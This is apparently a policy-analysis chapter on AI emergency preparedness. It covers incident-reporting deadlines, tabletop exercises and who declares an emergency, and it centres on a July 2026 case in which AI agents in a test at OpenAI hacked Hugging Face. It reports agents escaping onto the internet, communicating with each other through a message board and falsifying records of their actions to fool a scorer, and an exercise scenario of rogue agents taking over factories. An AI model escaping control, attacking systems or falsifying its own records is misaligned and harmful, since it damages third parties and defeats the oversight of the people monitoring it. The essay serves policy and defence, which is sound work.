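An alarm inside an AI company warns the people who run the system, but a government usually finds out later, from the company, a victim or the news. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion on July 16, 2026, four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed only long after the FBI had been told of the attack (summarized in Paganini, 2026). OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies. For several days, American officials could have known that an AI agent had attacked a company, but not that another American company was running it.

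### What RAND found missing in 2025

Somani and colleagues published their RAND study of emergency preparedness in July 2025, a year before the intrusion. Besides the missing warning signs and emergency thresholds, they found that independent evaluators checked little of the developers' testing and monitoring. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. The problem is worse with open models, because people can modify and run them with hardly any oversight. Companies' published safety frameworks differed on when to report a risk to someone more senior.

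Some of these gaps have narrowed. Somani and colleagues asked governments to consider mandatory incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns, and California now has both. Outside evaluators now work inside two of the leading developers, and OpenAI has its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

Governments still have few ways to check what a developer tells them. An IST survey of 111 national security experts, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, found that the US government cannot verify AI labs' claims. The survey measures opinion, but the events of July fit it, since most of what anyone knows about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. There is also still no threshold for an emergency. IST's warning scale does not assign actions to its levels.

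### Officials who could not tell who had attacked them

A second RAND project simulated such an event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, which began in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security.

In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

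Each run had 11 to 14 participants, for a total of 50. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group was all officials.

In the first half, everything turned on who had done it:

- If China was responsible, participants saw an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
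- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately, to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

The first response rules out the third, because a country can't easily mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation. The earlier rule for when to act shows how sure officials would need to be that China was responsible before mobilizing. Suppose mobilizing against China over a rogue AI's attack would do ten times as much harm as failing to mobilize over a Chinese one. Mobilizing then makes sense only if the chance that China did it is above 10/11, or about 91%. The factor of ten is invented, but investigators can rarely attribute a cyberattack with that much confidence in the first week.

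Participants dealt with this uncertainty partly by looking for steps that would help regardless of who the attacker was, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. This seems the most useful result of the exercise, because a government could prepare those steps now. But participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive action. They doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines, since private companies own and operate most of them.

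They asked for a way to trace an AI agent quickly to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In July 2026 the tracing depended on two companies comparing stolen credentials and a storage account, and it took nine days from the first loss of data. A government analyst with only Hugging Face's half of the evidence would probably have struggled. Smith and colleagues gave their participants the answer after a week, so the exercise is weak evidence of how long officials would hesitate without one. It was also designed to bring out issues, not to measure how often people chose each response.

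### Three more exercises in Europe, and two by IST

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer.

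Without an agreed threshold, the officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on its developer. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The scenario concerned misuse, but all three difficulties would also arise in a loss-of-control event. Acting against the developer may then be even harder, because it would be both the main witness and the party at fault.

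The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held its first exercise on April 8, 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Its report *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Signs of foreign interference followed, then hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and he doubted that anyone could write one that covered every case.

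IST ran a second exercise that also included elements of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the two exercises showed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. IST had set out to test whether that gap existed, but two workshops are a rather weak test. Huang's remark is more convincing evidence for the narrower claim that no plan was in place, since the European officials were still asking for one a year later.

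### What developers have to report

California has the most detailed law on paper. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

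- someone gets at a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

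New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, but its standard reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. For imminent danger, the Act has the same 24-hour rule as California's law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) call the two texts nearly identical, so largely the same events probably count under both.

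The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with other deadlines for other harms. Each period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

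The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. None of the deadlines is for reporting incidents, though an auditor could check whether a company can detect them.

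### When a report on the July intrusion would have been due

California's law mentions loss of control by name, but it may not have required any report of this incident, which is the best-documented case. The first three grounds for reporting don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth could apply, because some agents falsified records of their own actions and the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that none of this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

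The draft Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, defines a loss-of-control scenario much more broadly. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize it, the definition includes an AI system that operates beyond its intended scope or behaves contrary to instructions. That would cover the July attack, but also many trivial failures.

The European code fits the July event better because it names cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller role, was already on sale.

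If all three sets of rules had applied, including New York's, the due date would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, which could be any of several moments.

| If the clock started on | California (15 days) | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, port-sweep alert | July 12 | June 30 | July 2 |
| July 5, compromised package store found | July 20 | July 8 | July 10 |
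| July 8, agents back on the internet | July 23 | July 11 | July 13 |
| July 20, link to Hugging Face found | August 4 | July 23 | July 25 |

The last row is the most natural reading because it starts from when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21, well before every deadline in that row, so on this reading the deadlines would have made no difference.

Starting the reporting deadlines earlier would have helped only where the deadlines were shorter. On July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over one of the company's own systems. A report five days later would have reached the European authorities on July 10, a day before Hugging Face lost any data. Under California's rule, OpenAI could have waited until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

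The July 8 row is hypothetical, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the agents' return to the internet that night. If someone had noticed at once and then taken the full 72 hours to report it, the report would have arrived about four and a half hours before the first theft of data. Even New York's deadline is long for an event that moves this fast, and it is more useful to an authority that wants to learn from incidents than to one that hopes to stop them.

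### A clock that starts with recognition

All of these clocks begin when the developer knows something, so they come after the detection delay and do nothing to shorten it:

time until the government knows = detection delay + time taken to report

Anthropic took between six and eight months to find its January incident. If it took 210 days, the state would hear within 225 days of the incident under a 15-day reporting limit, or 213 days under a 72-hour limit. Cutting the reporting time by four-fifths shortens the total by only about 5%. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour limit as a key improvement on California's 15 days, and this is true for incidents that developers find quickly.

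A clock like this may give a company a reason not to look too closely, or to put off deciding what it has found. New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps with the delay, because a developer whose staff have seen the facts can't stop the clock by declining to draw the conclusion. But the facts still have to reach someone who understands them, which didn't happen at OpenAI in May.

Reports can shorten the delay for other companies, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old runs. But California keeps incident reports confidential. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public cannot get them through records requests and that companies may have trade secrets removed from the versions that legislators and the governor see. The state may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to, and it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security,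 according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

The office's first yearly report on incidents is due January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Another developer could wait up to a year to learn of a failure that its own systems might also have. A short anonymous notice to all large developers within a day or two would be far more useful for detection and give away few secrets.

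Two provisions of SB 53 apply even if the developer doesn't recognize an incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public may also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on the day it found its intruder. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, which seems backwards for incidents the developer has missed.

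### Evaluators inside the companies, and staff who speak to outsiders

News of an event can also come from outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

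An on-site evaluator could shorten the delay in detecting an event, which reporting deadlines don't do. An outside evaluator who heard about a message board in May might well have asked why agents were writing to each other. But a few evaluators will only ever read a small fraction of the logs, and the agreed scope of their work may exclude the test that goes wrong. Publishing findings is also a slow way to warn people, so during an event it would matter more whether evaluators are allowed to call a regulator without asking the company first.

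Employees see more than evaluators do, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain their position is. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

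Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs limits on what staff pass on, since details of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. Whoever is right, an employee who sees something odd may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator. The agreements OpenAI announced in November, including one with METR, may clarify what staff can say.

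California's law would only partly protect such an employee. It covers certain staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The law does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. In May, a message board among test agents might also not have looked like a catastrophic risk, so an employee who reported it outside the company might not have been protected.

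### Who declares an emergency?

Gruetzemacher has proposed part of an answer, as have Zhang and colleagues. Under Gruetzemacher's proposal, officials would decide during the event, and responses that would do more damage would need approval at a higher level. A developer could isolate a single data center without outside help. Cutting networks or denying computing power across a region would need higher authority, under national security rules that governments would have to write. Shutting down power supplies would need the highest political approval and extremely high confidence that the threat is real. For accidental events at the lower levels, automatic circuit-breakers would act first, without anyone declaring an event, and a compromised breaker should disconnect by default.

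To use this ladder, responders must first know whether the event is an accident or an AI system working against them, because the two call for different procedures. RAND's participants could not even tell whether they were facing an AI. Gruetzemacher also concedes that responders may not reach high confidence quickly, and suggests that the most drastic measures may therefore have to come last. He adds that a protocol for acting without orders may be needed if officials cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure.

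Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safety measures that follow when a model crosses one, so that nobody has to improvise or argue about the response during a crisis. These thresholds concern what a model can do in tests, so they give long-range warning, but a model can stay below all of them and still have escaped onto the internet. China's emergency law divides a response into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal mainly serves the first two, and they do not name anyone to declare that the rescue phase has begun.

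Advance commitments must also still be in force when they are needed. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and they take this as a reason to put such commitments into law.

The two proposals fit together fairly well. Developers must follow rules set in advance, and officials decide about networks and power. But both lack a named person to make decisions in the first hours, when the evidence is poor and the useful steps are still small. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide, and they let the test run. A law could give one official the power to order a developer to pause a test for a day on weak evidence, since a pause does little harm if the alarm is false. The cabinet would still have to decide whether to cut off a region's networks.
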